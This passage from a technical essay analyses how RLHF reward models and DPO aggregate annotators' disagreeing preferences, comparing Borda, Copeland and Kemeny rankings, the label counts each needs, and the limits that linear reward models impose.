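The fitted model must predict each player's actual number of wins. So if everyone plays everyone else equally often, ranking players by fitted strength gives the same order as counting their wins, which is what the Borda count does with votes.

According to Halpern and colleagues, Lester Ford also found this identity independently in 1957, Henry Daniels restated it in 1969, and Thomas Jech did so in 1983. All these authors assumed that the results really came from a Bradley–Terry model, but the interesting case for a theory of voting is when they do not. Halpern and colleagues credit *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) with the statement closest to the modern theorem. Siththaranjan and colleagues then brought the result to RLHF, noting that Arun Rajkumar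 and Shivani Agarwal had explored similar connections in 2014.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also explain why no other points system could take Borda's place. They prove that, among rules that award points by position on the ballot, only Borda and rescaled versions of it give a ranking that depends on the pairwise vote shares alone. Other points rules need information from the ballots that the vote shares leave out. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses b, a, c and another ranks them c, a, b. Every pairwise contest is tied, just as it would be if they ranked them a, b, c and c, b, a. But b and c get the first places in the first case, and a and c in the second, so a rule that counts first places can't be computed from vote shares alone. Copeland also depends only on vote shares, but it does not award points by position.

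### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. Disagreement between annotators is one case. In their model, a response a has utility u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. The vote share of a over b is the probability, over random z, that u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), with ties counting one half. The Borda theorem applies whatever z represents, because its proof uses only these vote shares.

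If z is the annotator's identity, the reward model combines different people's preferences. But z could also be the annotator's mood, information available to the annotator but not to the model, or the instructions the annotator received. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The reward model's input includes neither the customer's income nor how much the grant matters to each student, so the model learns to give lower rewards to responses that mention the grant.

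Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem in a simulation where the options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option a below 0.8 had utility a for everyone. An option a above 0.8 had utility 2a for half the population and zero for the other half, so the average utility rises steadily from 0 to 1. The Borda score rises to 0.9 just below the cutoff, then drops to 0.45 because half the population ranks the options above 0.8 last. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda score, including the drop.

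They also trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained a safe response and a harmful one.

| Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with annotators about helpfulness |
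|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful response in a quarter of the pairs. This shows that mixing two standards can produce a reward model that meets neither reliably. The result is weaker evidence for Borda count in particular, because many other ways of averaging the two standards would also give a figure between 3.7% and 52.4%.

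Siththaranjan and colleagues had to change the dataset to get a clear test, because context is hidden only if the reward model cannot infer it from the prompt and the response. In the original data, the prompts revealed which standard applied. Most prompts in the helpfulness part were harmless requests, while many in the other part were designed to elicit harmful answers, so a reward model could learn to apply a different standard to each part. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

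Distributional preference learning, the proposed remedy, makes the reward model output a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign of hidden context. In one version, the response explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. Scoring each response by the low end of its range reduced the share of harmful choices to between 13% and 20%, depending on the version.

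### What the theorem assumes

The theorem also holds for limited data if every pair has the same number of votes. The fitted rewards then follow the Borda ranking of those votes exactly, as they do for the five annotators in the colour example. A large sample matters because it brings the vote shares close to those of the whole population.

A finite best fit must also exist. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives the condition that a chain of recorded wins must lead from any response to any other. The colour example meets this condition even though green never beats red, because green has votes over blue and blue has votes over red. But if one response wins every vote, the loss keeps falling as its reward grows, so there is no finite best fit.

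Newman recommends avoiding this by assuming in advance that each response's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. This is mathematically equivalent to giving each response one extra win and one extra loss against an opponent whose reward is zero. The extra term rises with the reward, so the ranking still follows Borda count if all pairs have the same number of votes.

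This condition fails for any prompt with only two responses and a single label, where Borda and Copeland cannot differ. Labels then disagree across similar prompts, and the reward model can resolve the disagreement only by giving similar responses similar rewards. The theorem does not cover this step because it assumes that each response's score can be set independently. A neural network computes all its scores from shared parameters, which can make its ranking differ from the Borda ranking.

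### How the choice of opponents changes the ranking

Because the theorem's Borda scores weight each opponent by how often it is drawn, red's score minus blue's is

$$\text{Borda}(R) - \text{Borda}(B) = 0.5\,D(G) - 0.1$$

Red comes first only if green makes up more than a fifth of the drawn responses. When the three colours are equally common, green's share is a third and red wins. If the language model that writes the candidates produces green only 10% of the time, blue wins. In that case, if red and blue are equally common, blue scores 0.555 and red scores 0.505. Near-duplicates of green can change the winner back to red, because each copy is another opponent that red beats unanimously.

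The choice of opponents would not matter if annotators followed a Bradley–Terry model, because rewards that matched every vote share exactly would make every term of the derivative zero, whatever the weights. A developer who regards disagreement as noise therefore has little reason to worry about which pairs annotators see, as long as each pair gets enough data. If annotators' preferences do differ, the choice of pairs helps determine whose preferences prevail.

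The last step of the proof fails when some pairs receive extra votes and responses face different mixes of opponents, because their average vote shares are then no longer comparable. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia write the fitting problem in terms of how many times each response beats each other response, so a pair with ten times as many votes has ten times the weight. The best fit still matches each response's predicted number of wins to its actual number.

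In one example from Noothigattu and colleagues, a beats b 100 times, b beats c once, and c beats a once. Each response has one unanimous win and one unanimous loss, so Borda and Copeland both give a three-way tie if they use vote shares. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks a first, c second and b third, with gaps of about 2.3 between neighbours. It puts the chance that a beats c at 91%, although the only vote on that pair went to c. Noothigattu and colleagues think it reasonable to put a above b here, and 100 votes are better evidence than one. But if the sample sizes reflect only a developer's choices about what to label, they aren't evidence of how strongly people prefer a.

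Uneven sampling can also change the winner in the colour example. Suppose annotators divide as before on every pair, but the developer collects more votes on red against blue because that contest is close. With twice as many votes on this pair as on each of the others, red and blue get equal rewards. With three times as many, blue comes first, and the model predicts that 47% prefer red to blue. Extra labels on close pairs are a natural use of an annotation budget, but here they move the reward model away from the Borda ranking.

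### Does direct preference optimisation inherit the result?

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model first. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It uses the same logistic loss, but replaces the reward with a score calculated from the language model's own probabilities. If π(a) is the probability that the model being trained gives to response a, and π₀(a) is the probability that it gave before training, the score is

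$$r(a) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

where τ is a positive number that the developer chooses. In the idealised case, every set of rewards corresponds to some set of probabilities: multiply each π₀(a) by e raised to the power r(a)/τ, then rescale the results to add up to one. Rescaling changes every score by the same amount, which does not affect the loss. The Borda theorem therefore applies to DPO under the same assumptions.

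The Borda ranking applies to the ratio π(a)/π₀(a), not to π(a). As Wills and colleagues point out, DPO compares how much the probabilities of two responses have changed, so the preferred response can remain less likely than the other. Suppose the original model answers red 20% of the time, blue 60% and green 20%. With τ = 1, the colour preferences change these figures to about 29%, 65% and 6%. Red has the largest proportional gain because it has the highest Borda score, but blue is still the most common answer. With τ = 0.1, red rises to about 88%.

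Halpern and colleagues derive the same formula for RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the original model, so in the idealised case the two methods produce the same final probabilities. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that without the penalty, RLHF selects the response with the highest Borda score. They describe DPO as a generalisation that adds the penalty.

In practice, DPO has the same limitations as reward modelling. The pairs may be unevenly sampled, and a language model cannot adjust the probability of each response independently. DPO also has a problem of its own, because its loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Wills and colleagues warn that training can therefore lower the probabilities of both responses in a pair, as long as the preferred one falls by a smaller proportion. The lost probability goes to other responses, which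 the annotators may never have compared.

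## How can a reward model be made to rank responses by Copeland score?

The simplest way to get a Copeland ranking is to replace all the votes on each pair of responses with one majority label, then fit the reward model with the usual loss. The response that most annotators prefer gets 1, and the other gets 0. The proof of the Borda theorem still applies, because it only requires the two numbers for each pair to add up to one, as vote shares do, so the model ranks responses by the sum of their labels. That sum is the number of majorities a response wins, which is its Copeland score.

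### Training on majority labels

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, call this method Copeland RLHF. Their loss is

$$L(r) = -\sum_{a \neq b} \mathbf{1}\big[P(a \text{ over } b) > \tfrac{1}{2}\big]\,\log \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

The condition in brackets counts as 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false, so each pair contributes one term, for the response that won it. At a finite minimum,

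$$\sum_{b \neq a} \mathbf{1}\big[P(a \text{ over } b) > \tfrac{1}{2}\big] = \sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

If there are no ties, the left side is a's Copeland score. The right side is the same expression as in the Borda proof, so the rest of that proof applies unchanged and shows that a has a higher reward than b exactly when a wins more majorities. Xiao and colleagues derive this result, Lemma 3.5 in their paper, from a more general lemma. That lemma also yields the Borda result because it allows any weights on the two directions as long as they have the same sum for every pair.

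In the colour example, blue is labelled as preferred to both red and green, and red is labelled as preferred to green. The new loss therefore ranks the colours blue, red, green, whereas the standard loss ranks them red, blue, green.

Majority labels also remove one effect of uneven sampling. Under the standard loss, tripling the number of votes on red against blue changed the winner. With majority labels, each pair has one label regardless of how many votes it received, so extra votes only make the label more reliable. But a pair with no votes still has no label, and responses that face different opponents are still not comparable.

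The handling of ties matters with small panels, since four annotators will often split evenly. Xiao and colleagues assume that there are no ties or that the developer breaks them arbitrarily. As written, their loss gives a tied pair no weight in either direction, so the two directions' weights no longer add up to the same total for every pair. Giving each direction a weight of one half fixes this and matches the half point that the Copeland rule awards for a tie.

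The method also discards the size of each majority. If disagreement is only noise around a Bradley–Terry model, this has no benefit, because Borda and Copeland then give the same ranking, and it loses the information that vote shares contain about the gaps between rewards. If people want different things, the training data no longer includes the size of the minority, which affects the responses people get from the trained model.

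### Rewards that grow without limit

A Condorcet winner wins all its majority labels, so the loss has no finite minimum. The proof of Lemma 3.5 sets the derivative to zero at a minimum, so it does not cover preferences with a Condorcet winner, which are the ones for which the choice between Copeland and Borda is clearest.

We can divide the responses into as many groups as possible such that every member of a higher group beats every member of a lower one. As the loss approaches its lower limit, the reward gaps between groups grow without bound, while the rewards within each group settle into order by number of wins. Members of a higher group have more total wins than members of a lower one, so the complete order is still the Copeland order.

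A developer can keep the rewards finite by using the same penalty on large rewards as in the Borda theorem. This penalty doesn't change the Copeland order for any positive λ. For the colours, blue is about 1.8 above red and red is about 1.8 above green when λ = 0.1, and both gaps are about 3.4 when λ = 0.01. The gaps are equal even though 60% of annotators prefer blue to red and 100% prefer red to green, and their size depends on the penalty and not on the annotators.

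Stopping training early also keeps the rewards finite. In the idealised case, if training starts from equal rewards and takes small steps, the rewards follow the Copeland order at every stage. Whenever two responses have equal rewards, the one with more wins pulls ahead, so the one with fewer wins can never overtake it.

The lack of a minimum has a more visible effect in direct preference optimisation, where the reward is τ times the logarithm of a probability ratio. As the reward gap grows without limit, the model stops producing the losing responses. In the idealised case, training on majority labels for the colours would push the probability of blue towards 100% for any τ, even though two of the five annotators rank it last.

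### Do developers already use majority labels?

Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent deployments treat the size of the majority as noise. They cite eight publications, including *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020) and *Constitutional AI* (2022), but do not describe how the labels were made in any of them.

Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, think that each comparison usually has only one annotator, because a second would double the cost of annotation, though they mention that some studies assume aggregated labels. With only one annotator there is no majority to take, so Copeland RLHF is the same as standard RLHF.

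These accounts may describe different datasets. Majority labels matter only where several people judge the same pair, as in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The two papers' claims don't establish how often developers combine such judgements into one label rather than training on the separate votes.

### Does one label per pair find the Condorcet winner?

Xiao and colleagues also argue that standard RLHF already finds the Condorcet winner under realistic conditions. They assume that exactly one annotator labels each pair, so every observed vote share is 0 or 1 and the standard loss equals the majority-label loss. They prove that the reward model then ranks the Condorcet winner first if there is one, and suggest that this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice.

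The theorem is correct about the labels in the dataset, but it establishes only that a response wins its single label against each rival. For the explanation to hold, most people must prefer that response to each rival, and a single label per pair doesn't guarantee this.

Suppose that, in the colour example, a developer draws one annotator at random for each pair. Red always beats green, and it beats blue with probability 0.4, so it wins both its contests with probability 0.4. Blue wins both with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In the remaining 24% of cases, blue beats red, red beats green and green beats blue, so the fitted rewards are all equal. The reward model is therefore more likely to rank red first than blue, although blue is the Condorcet winner in the population.

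Red's expected number of wins is 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, blue's is 1.2 and green's is 0.4, the same as their Borda scores. This holds in general because a response's chance of winning a single random label is its vote share. Rounding a single vote to 0 or 1 has no effect because the vote is already 0 or 1.

With more annotators per pair, the majority label becomes more reliable and the result moves towards Copeland. The table assumes a separate random draw of annotators for each pair.

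| Annotators per pair | Blue wins both contests | Red wins both contests | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| 3 | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| 15 | 62% | 21% | 17% |
| 101 | 96% | 2% | 2% |

A dataset usually contains many similar prompts, and a neural network has to give similar responses similar rewards. If a thousand prompts offer effectively the same choice between three colours, and each pair has one label per prompt, the vote shares in the training data are close to 40%, 60% and 100%, and the network learns the Borda ranking. Using the majority label from three annotators per pair would still leave red ahead of blue. It would raise blue's share of the labels against each rival from 60% to 64.8%, which gives blue 1.30 expected wins and red 1.35. With five annotators, blue leads by 1.37 to 1.32. Majority labels from a small panel therefore produce scores between those of Borda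 and Copeland.

The labels may also not be independent. Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of its InstructGPT project, in which a labeller ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, producing 6 to 36 pairs. Xiao and colleagues know of no rule that these labels must form a strict ranking, and they allow one annotator's labels to be cyclic. But if the annotator does provide a ranking, the annotator's first choice is always its Condorcet winner. Blue would then come first 60% of the time and red 40%. In the 21-voter election from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only six voters put the election's Condorcet winner first, so a randomly chosen voter would rank it first 29% of the time.

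Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with Condorcet "largely incidental", a consequence of having only one label per comparison, and recommend majority labels for developers who collect several. That recommendation seems sounder than the explanation of RLHF's success, but it is more expensive because it requires many more annotators and much more data, which they name as the method's main limitation.

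### How many labels does each rule need?

To compute a Copeland score, a developer must know which way each majority goes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits the chance of getting one wrong. If the vote share is a distance ε from one half, the probability that the majority of n independent labels points the wrong way is at most

$$e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

About 1.5/ε² labels are enough to identify the response that most people prefer in a pair with 95% confidence, where ε is the gap between the majority's share and 50%. This bound gives 150 labels for a 60–40 pair and 15,000 for a 51–49 pair. A more exact calculation gives about 65 and 6,800, so the closer pair still needs about a hundred times as many labels.

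A developer can estimate a response's Borda score, which is its average vote share, by comparing it once with each of a random sample of opponents and taking its win rate. This does not require knowing which response the majority prefers in any particular contest. Mistaking 51% for 49% in a close contest changes the score very little.

*Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) gives an extreme example in which response c beats every other response with 51% of the votes, while response b gets 49% against c but beats all the rest unanimously. Suppose there are ten responses and the other eight are evenly matched. The average vote share is then 94% for b and 51% for c. By Hoeffding's inequality, 57 labels per response, or 570 in all, are enough to identify b as the Borda winner with 95% confidence. Identifying c as the Copeland winner takes about 15,000 labels for the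 comparison between b and c alone.

Jamieson and colleagues conclude that the Borda winner is more robust to estimation errors, and *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* repeats the point. This is true of their example but not of every set of preferences, because Copeland needs many labels when majorities are close, and Borda needs many when average scores are close. Suppose that 81% of annotators preferred red to green, instead of all of them, with blue still getting 60% against each. Red would have a Borda score of 1.21 and blue 1.20. By the same bound, separating the two averages would take almost 300,000 labels for each colour, while the closest majority would still need only 150.

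Asking annotators to rank all the responses reduces the number of labels needed, because each ranking provides a vote on every pair. With ten responses and majorities of at least 60%, about 340 complete rankings are enough to get all 45 majorities right with 95% confidence. Separate comparisons would require about 340 for each pair, or 15,300 in total, though ranking ten responses is much more work than comparing two.

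The number of sampled rankings sufficient to find the Copeland winner grows slowly as responses are added. *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections* (2015) proves that a sample of order log³(m/δ)/ε² ballots is enough for m candidates with error probability δ, where ε is the fraction of all ballots that would have to change to alter the result. The paper also finds that its method has to estimate pairwise margins more accurately for Copeland than for maximin, a rule that scores each candidate by its worst head-to-head result.

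### Choosing which pair to compare next

A developer can get by with fewer labels by choosing each comparison based on earlier results. Algorithms that do this are called dueling bandits. Researchers developed them for uses such as comparing search engines, and most look for a single winner.

Jamieson and colleagues use the random-opponent method to turn finding the Borda winner into an ordinary bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options, sees a noisy reward and tries to find the option with the highest average reward. They prove that, without further assumptions about the preferences, no algorithm can do much better than this method. The number of comparisons must grow with the sum, over all the losing responses, of one over the squared gap between the winner's average vote share and that response's.

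One algorithm in *Copeland Dueling Bandits* adapts the random-opponent idea to Copeland. It repeats the comparison with each random opponent until the winner is nearly certain, then records only a 1 or a 0. This can waste many comparisons on two evenly matched responses that have no chance of being the Copeland winner. The paper's other algorithm avoids some of this waste. It keeps an upper and a lower estimate of each vote share, picks a response that could still be the Copeland winner, and compares it with an opponent it has not yet clearly beaten or lost to.

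The known costs, ignoring logarithmic factors, are as follows. Δ is the smallest relevant gap, but its meaning depends on the target.

| Target among m responses | Order of comparisons | What Δ measures |
|---|---|---|
| Borda winner | m/Δ² | Difference between the best average vote share and another |
| Copeland winner, worst case | m²/Δ² | Distance of a vote share from one half |
| Condorcet winner, if one is known to exist | m/Δ² | Distance of the winner's vote shares from one half |

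*Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (2020) gives the Borda figure as a lower bound. The Copeland figure comes from *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* (Bengs, Haddenhorst and Hüllermeier, 2023), which proves that every algorithm needs that many comparisons for some preferences. In the hard cases, even the Copeland winner wins only about half its contests, and many results could therefore affect which response comes first. If the majorities are transitive, a version of the paper's algorithm reduces the growth in comparisons from m² to roughly m log m.

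Bengs and colleagues also let annotators answer that two responses are equally good. If this is the most common answer for a pair, the pair counts as a tie and each response gets half a point. Developers can use this instead of forcing a choice on every pair, but a tie then means widespread indifference rather than an even split.

Jamieson and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the best known methods for finding a Condorcet winner needed a number of comparisons that grew at least quadratically with the number of responses, which they saw as a reason to prefer Borda. That reason is now weaker because newer algorithms need fewer comparisons. In *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) credit a 2024 algorithm by Maiti and colleagues with the linear figure in the table, and their own algorithm can need even fewer.

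Their improvement comes from having two ways to identify a Condorcet winner. An algorithm can show either that the winner beats every rival or that every rival loses to at least one response. In the ten-response example, proving that c wins all nine of its contests takes about 15,000 comparisons for each. But b beats the other eight responses unanimously, so a handful of comparisons is enough to rule out each of them, and only the contest between b and c still takes many. Because the algorithm is not told in advance that b is the opponent to use, Saad and colleagues divide the comparisons between finding a strong opponent for each response and confirming that this opponent wins. They prove that no algorithm can avoid this trade-off.

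These results apply only partly to reward modelling. A reward model has to score every response, so majority preferences between the losing responses also matter. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) reports that SAVAGE, a general method for finding either a Borda or a Copeland winner, needs on the order of m² comparisons when it assumes nothing about the preferences. RLHF datasets also tend to have many prompts with few responses each, while dueling bandit methods assume one set of options that many people can compare repeatedly.

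Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulate a case closer to RLHF, with 100 items and a limited number of comparisons. They use "Copeland" to mean comparing each of the 4,950 pairs once and counting each item's wins. The expected count is the Borda score, so their results don't show how well majority labels work. Scores estimated this way had a correlation of about 0.96 with the true values. A tournament that chose the pairs whose outcomes seemed most uncertain did slightly better with about a ninth of the comparisons.

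The simulation gives each item a single true value and treats disagreement as noise, so the only question is how to estimate the ranking from as few comparisons as possible. When people's preferences differ, extra comparisons of close pairs can also change the ranking, as they did in the colour example.

### Soft Copeland and Kemeny's rule

If a loss function could produce a Copeland ranking directly from individual votes, there would be no need to collect several labels and combine them first. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose such a loss, called Soft Copeland. For one comparison of a and b, let Δ be r(a) − r(b), and let y be 1 if the annotator preferred a and −1 if the annotator preferred b. The loss is

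$$-y\,s(\Delta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2, \qquad s(\Delta) = \tanh\!\Big[\beta\big(\sigma(\Delta/\tau) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big]$$

The function s is an S-shaped curve that is close to 1 when a's reward is well above b's and close to −1 when it is well below. The parameters τ and β control how sharply it changes in between. Once a pair is clearly in the right order, widening the gap hardly reduces the loss, much as Copeland gives no extra credit for a larger majority. The term with λ keeps the rewards finite.

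An and colleagues prove two theorems about this loss, but neither shows that minimising it ranks responses by Copeland score. The first is that, for a single pair, the best reward gap favours the response that the majority prefers. They point out that the standard logistic loss has the same property, yet that loss gives a Borda ranking once several pairs share one set of rewards. The second concerns rewards the model has already learned. It shows that a smoothed count of the responses below a given response, minus those above it, approaches the exact count as s becomes a sharp step. This holds for any set of rewards, including those that give a Borda ranking.

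To find out which ranking the loss favours, one has to add it up over all pairs. Averaging over annotators replaces y with the margin of the majority, so the total is

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \Big[-\big(P(a \text{ over } b) - P(b \text{ over } a)\big)\,s(\Delta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2\Big]$$

As β grows, s(Δ) approaches 1 if a has a higher reward than b and −1 if b has the higher reward. Even tiny reward gaps then bring s(Δ) close to these limits, so the penalty can approach zero. The loss becomes the sum of the margins that the ranking contradicts minus the sum of those it respects. A 99% majority therefore has 49 times the weight of a 51% majority, whereas Copeland would count them equally.

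This is the objective of Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual votes. For the colours, the ranking blue, red, green contradicts 4 of the 15 votes, and red, blue, green contradicts 5, so Kemeny's rule puts blue first. The rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first, because moving that response to the top makes the ranking agree with majorities it had contradicted.

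An and colleagues also propose a loss for Kemeny's rule, Soft Kemeny, defined as σ(−yΔ/τ). It is close to 0 if the rewards agree with the annotator and close to 1 if they don't. They prove that as τ approaches 0, minimizing this loss gives a Kemeny ranking, provided the model can represent one. As β grows, Soft Copeland has the same limit. The two losses are also nearly the same when β is small, because tanh is then almost linear and the first term of Soft Copeland is roughly β times the Soft Kemeny loss, plus a constant.

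Kemeny's rule and Copeland can disagree when there is no Condorcet winner. In the earlier three-response cycle, Copeland ties all the responses and Borda puts b first. Kemeny's rule ranks them a, b, c, which contradicts only the weakest majority, the 55% who prefer c to a.

An and colleagues fit one reward per response to simulated votes on five, seven or nine alternatives. The four kinds of simulated population had clear utilities, sharply separated utilities, near-ties or cycles. They report that Soft Copeland found the Copeland winner reliably when the majority structure was stable and less reliably near ties. Soft Kemeny produced rankings closer to the Kemeny ranking than the logistic loss did. In a second experiment, which mixed groups with different utilities, the logistic loss often missed the Condorcet winner, Soft Copeland found it when it was stable, and Soft Kemeny always found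 it.

One would expect these results if both new losses followed Kemeny's rule, since Kemeny and Copeland choose the same response whenever there is a Condorcet winner. It is harder to explain why, as An and colleagues report, the logistic loss stayed far from the Kemeny ranking even in the populations with clear utilities. If the vote shares there depended only on differences in utility, then Borda, Copeland and Kemeny would all rank the responses by utility, and a well-fitted logistic model should do the same. The gap may therefore come from sampling or optimisation rather than the voting rule.

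A clearer test would use preferences for which Copeland and Kemeny have different sole winners, which requires at least five responses if there are no ties. Suppose a beats b, c and d with 60% each but gets only 20% against e. Response e also beats b with 60%, but loses to c and d with 49% each. Response b beats c and d, and c beats d, all with 60%. Copeland ranks a first because it has three wins and no other response has more than two. Kemeny's rule ranks e first because the ranking e, a, b, c, d contradicts only two majorities of 51%, while any ranking with a first contradicts the 80% majority for e over a. On these preferences, the majority-label loss would rank a first, and Soft Copeland with a large β should rank e first.

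## What changes when the reward must be computed from features of a response?

In practice, a reward model computes every reward from the same parameters, so raising one response's reward also changes the rewards of others. A Bradley–Terry fit can then differ so much from the Borda ranking that it places a response above one that every annotator prefers to it. Training on majority labels prevents some of these errors but not all, because the model cannot produce certain Copeland rankings with any choice of parameters.

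### Rewards that share their weights

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, which they call linear social choice. Each response a has a known list of d numbers, its feature vector x(a), and its reward is a weighted sum of those numbers:

$$r(a) = \theta_1 x_1(a) + \theta_2 x_2(a) + \dots + \theta_d x_d(a)$$

Training can change only the weights θ. Halpern and colleagues explain that this matches one way of building a reward model, in which developers remove the last layer of a pretrained language model, use the rest to turn each response into features, and train only the weights on those features. Developers often train the features as well, so the linear model is a simplification. Ge and colleagues also assume that each annotator's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features, with weights that are specific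 to that annotator.

Only some rankings are possible in this model. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, place three responses at 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A positive weight ranks them in one order and a negative weight in the reverse order, so the other four of the six rankings are impossible. If the feature is length, the reward model can rank the longest or the shortest answer first, but never the middle one.

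More features allow more rankings. With two features, each pair of responses switches order twice as the weights turn through a full circle, so ten responses have at most 90 possible rankings out of 3,628,800. With d features, any ranking of up to d + 1 responses is possible unless their feature vectors are affinely dependent. Language models produce hundreds or thousands of features, so they could express any ranking of the handful of responses to one prompt. The restriction still matters because the same weights must rank the responses to every prompt.

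### Why the fit no longer follows the Borda count

With free scores, the Borda theorem comes from one equation per response: its predicted average vote share must equal its actual one. With shared weights there is only one equation per feature. If annotators have judged every pair equally often, setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero gives

$$\sum_a \Big[\text{Borda}(a) - \sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)\Big]\, x(a) = 0$$

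The bracket is the error in a's predicted Borda score. These errors only have to sum to zero after each is multiplied by its response's features, so individual errors can now be nonzero.

Suppose five annotators compare four responses, and each response has a score for accuracy and a score for warmth. Four annotators care only about accuracy and the fifth only about warmth. The table shows the best Bradley–Terry fit, with response a's reward set to zero.

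| Response | Accuracy | Warmth | Borda score | Predicted Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50 | 60 | 0.4 | 1.03 | 0 |
| b | 51 | 70 | 1.4 | 0.90 | −0.15 |
| c | 52 | 20 | 1.8 | 1.66 | 0.71 |
| d | 100 | 10 | 2.4 | 2.42 | 1.65 |

Response b is more accurate and warmer than response a, so all five annotators prefer b, but the reward model ranks a above b. The fitted weights are about 0.016 per point of accuracy and −0.017 per point of warmth, although no annotator dislikes warmth.

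Warmth gets a negative weight because votes do not record how much better a response is. Response c is two points more accurate than a, and d is 50 points more accurate, yet each beats a with 80% of the votes. To predict c's vote share from accuracy alone, the model would need a weight of about 0.69 per point. That weight would put d's reward about 35 above a's, so the fifth annotator's vote for a over d would add about 35 to the loss. Because c is also 40 points less warm than a, the model can reach a much lower loss by giving warmth a negative weight, which lowers b's reward.

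Putting all the weight on accuracy gives a better ranking, d, c, b, a, which is both the Borda and the Copeland ranking and matches the majority preference on every pair. However, other weights give a lower loss.

### Unanimous preferences can lose under any convex loss

The example violates two conditions that Ge and colleagues use to judge a rule. The Pareto condition requires the final ranking to place one response above another if every annotator prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists. In the linear model, they require this only if some choice of weights can produce that ranking.

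Changing the loss function provably does not solve the problem. The loss on one vote is a function ℓ of the rejected response's reward minus the preferred one's. If ℓ is smaller at some reward gap than at zero, and is either strictly convex or convex and never decreasing, then some set of features and votes makes the fitted ranking violate both conditions. The theorem covers the logistic loss used in the Bradley–Terry model, the hinge loss and the exponential loss.

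The proof starts with three responses with feature vectors (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A majority ranks them in that order, and the rest rank them in reverse. The weights that minimize the logistic loss then use only the first feature.

Next, each response gets a near-identical twin. Each comparison between two different originals now appears in four nearly identical versions, and the comparisons between a response and its own twin barely affect the loss, so the best weights hardly change. The twin of (0, 0) is slightly lower on the first feature and higher by an even smaller amount on the second. The minority prefers the twin because they want less of the first feature, and the majority also prefers it because they care almost entirely about the second. But the fitted reward depends almost entirely on the first feature, so it ranks the twin below the original.

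The published proof gives the majority equal weights on the two features, which would make them prefer the original. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that this mistake can be corrected, and a small enough weight on the first feature corrects it. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) also shows that one twin is enough, which reduces the construction from six responses to four.

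### What majority labels repair, and what they cannot

If the developer replaces the votes in the accuracy example with majority labels, the linear model ranks the responses correctly. All six labels agree with the order of accuracy, so raising the weight on accuracy pushes the loss towards its lower limit. Ge and colleagues prove this for any loss function ℓ that never decreases and has some value below ℓ(0). If the weights can match every majority, scaling them up brings the loss arbitrarily close to its lower limit, while any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong, which adds at least ℓ(0) to the loss. Training on majority labels therefore satisfies pairwise majority consistency even with shared weights.

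A reward computed from features cannot always match every majority, even when the majorities form no cycle. Ge and colleagues give an example with three features and seven responses. Six responses score 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the other two, while the seventh, m, scores ¼ on all three. Each of three annotators cares mostly about a different feature, ranks the response with a 1 on that feature first, and ranks m second. So m beats three responses by 2 to 1 and the other three unanimously, which makes it the Condorcet winner. It is also the Borda winner.

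No linear reward can put m first. The reward of m is a quarter of the sum of the three weights, which is at most three quarters of the largest absolute weight, and one of the other six responses has a reward equal to that largest absolute weight. In general, a linear reward is highest at an outer corner of the set of responses, so a compromise in the middle can never rank strictly first, even if it is everybody's second choice.

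This limit applies to rankings, but a rule that only had to pick one response could pick m. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) studies such single-winner rules and bounds how much total utility they can lose. The bound depends on the number of features, regardless of how many responses there are.

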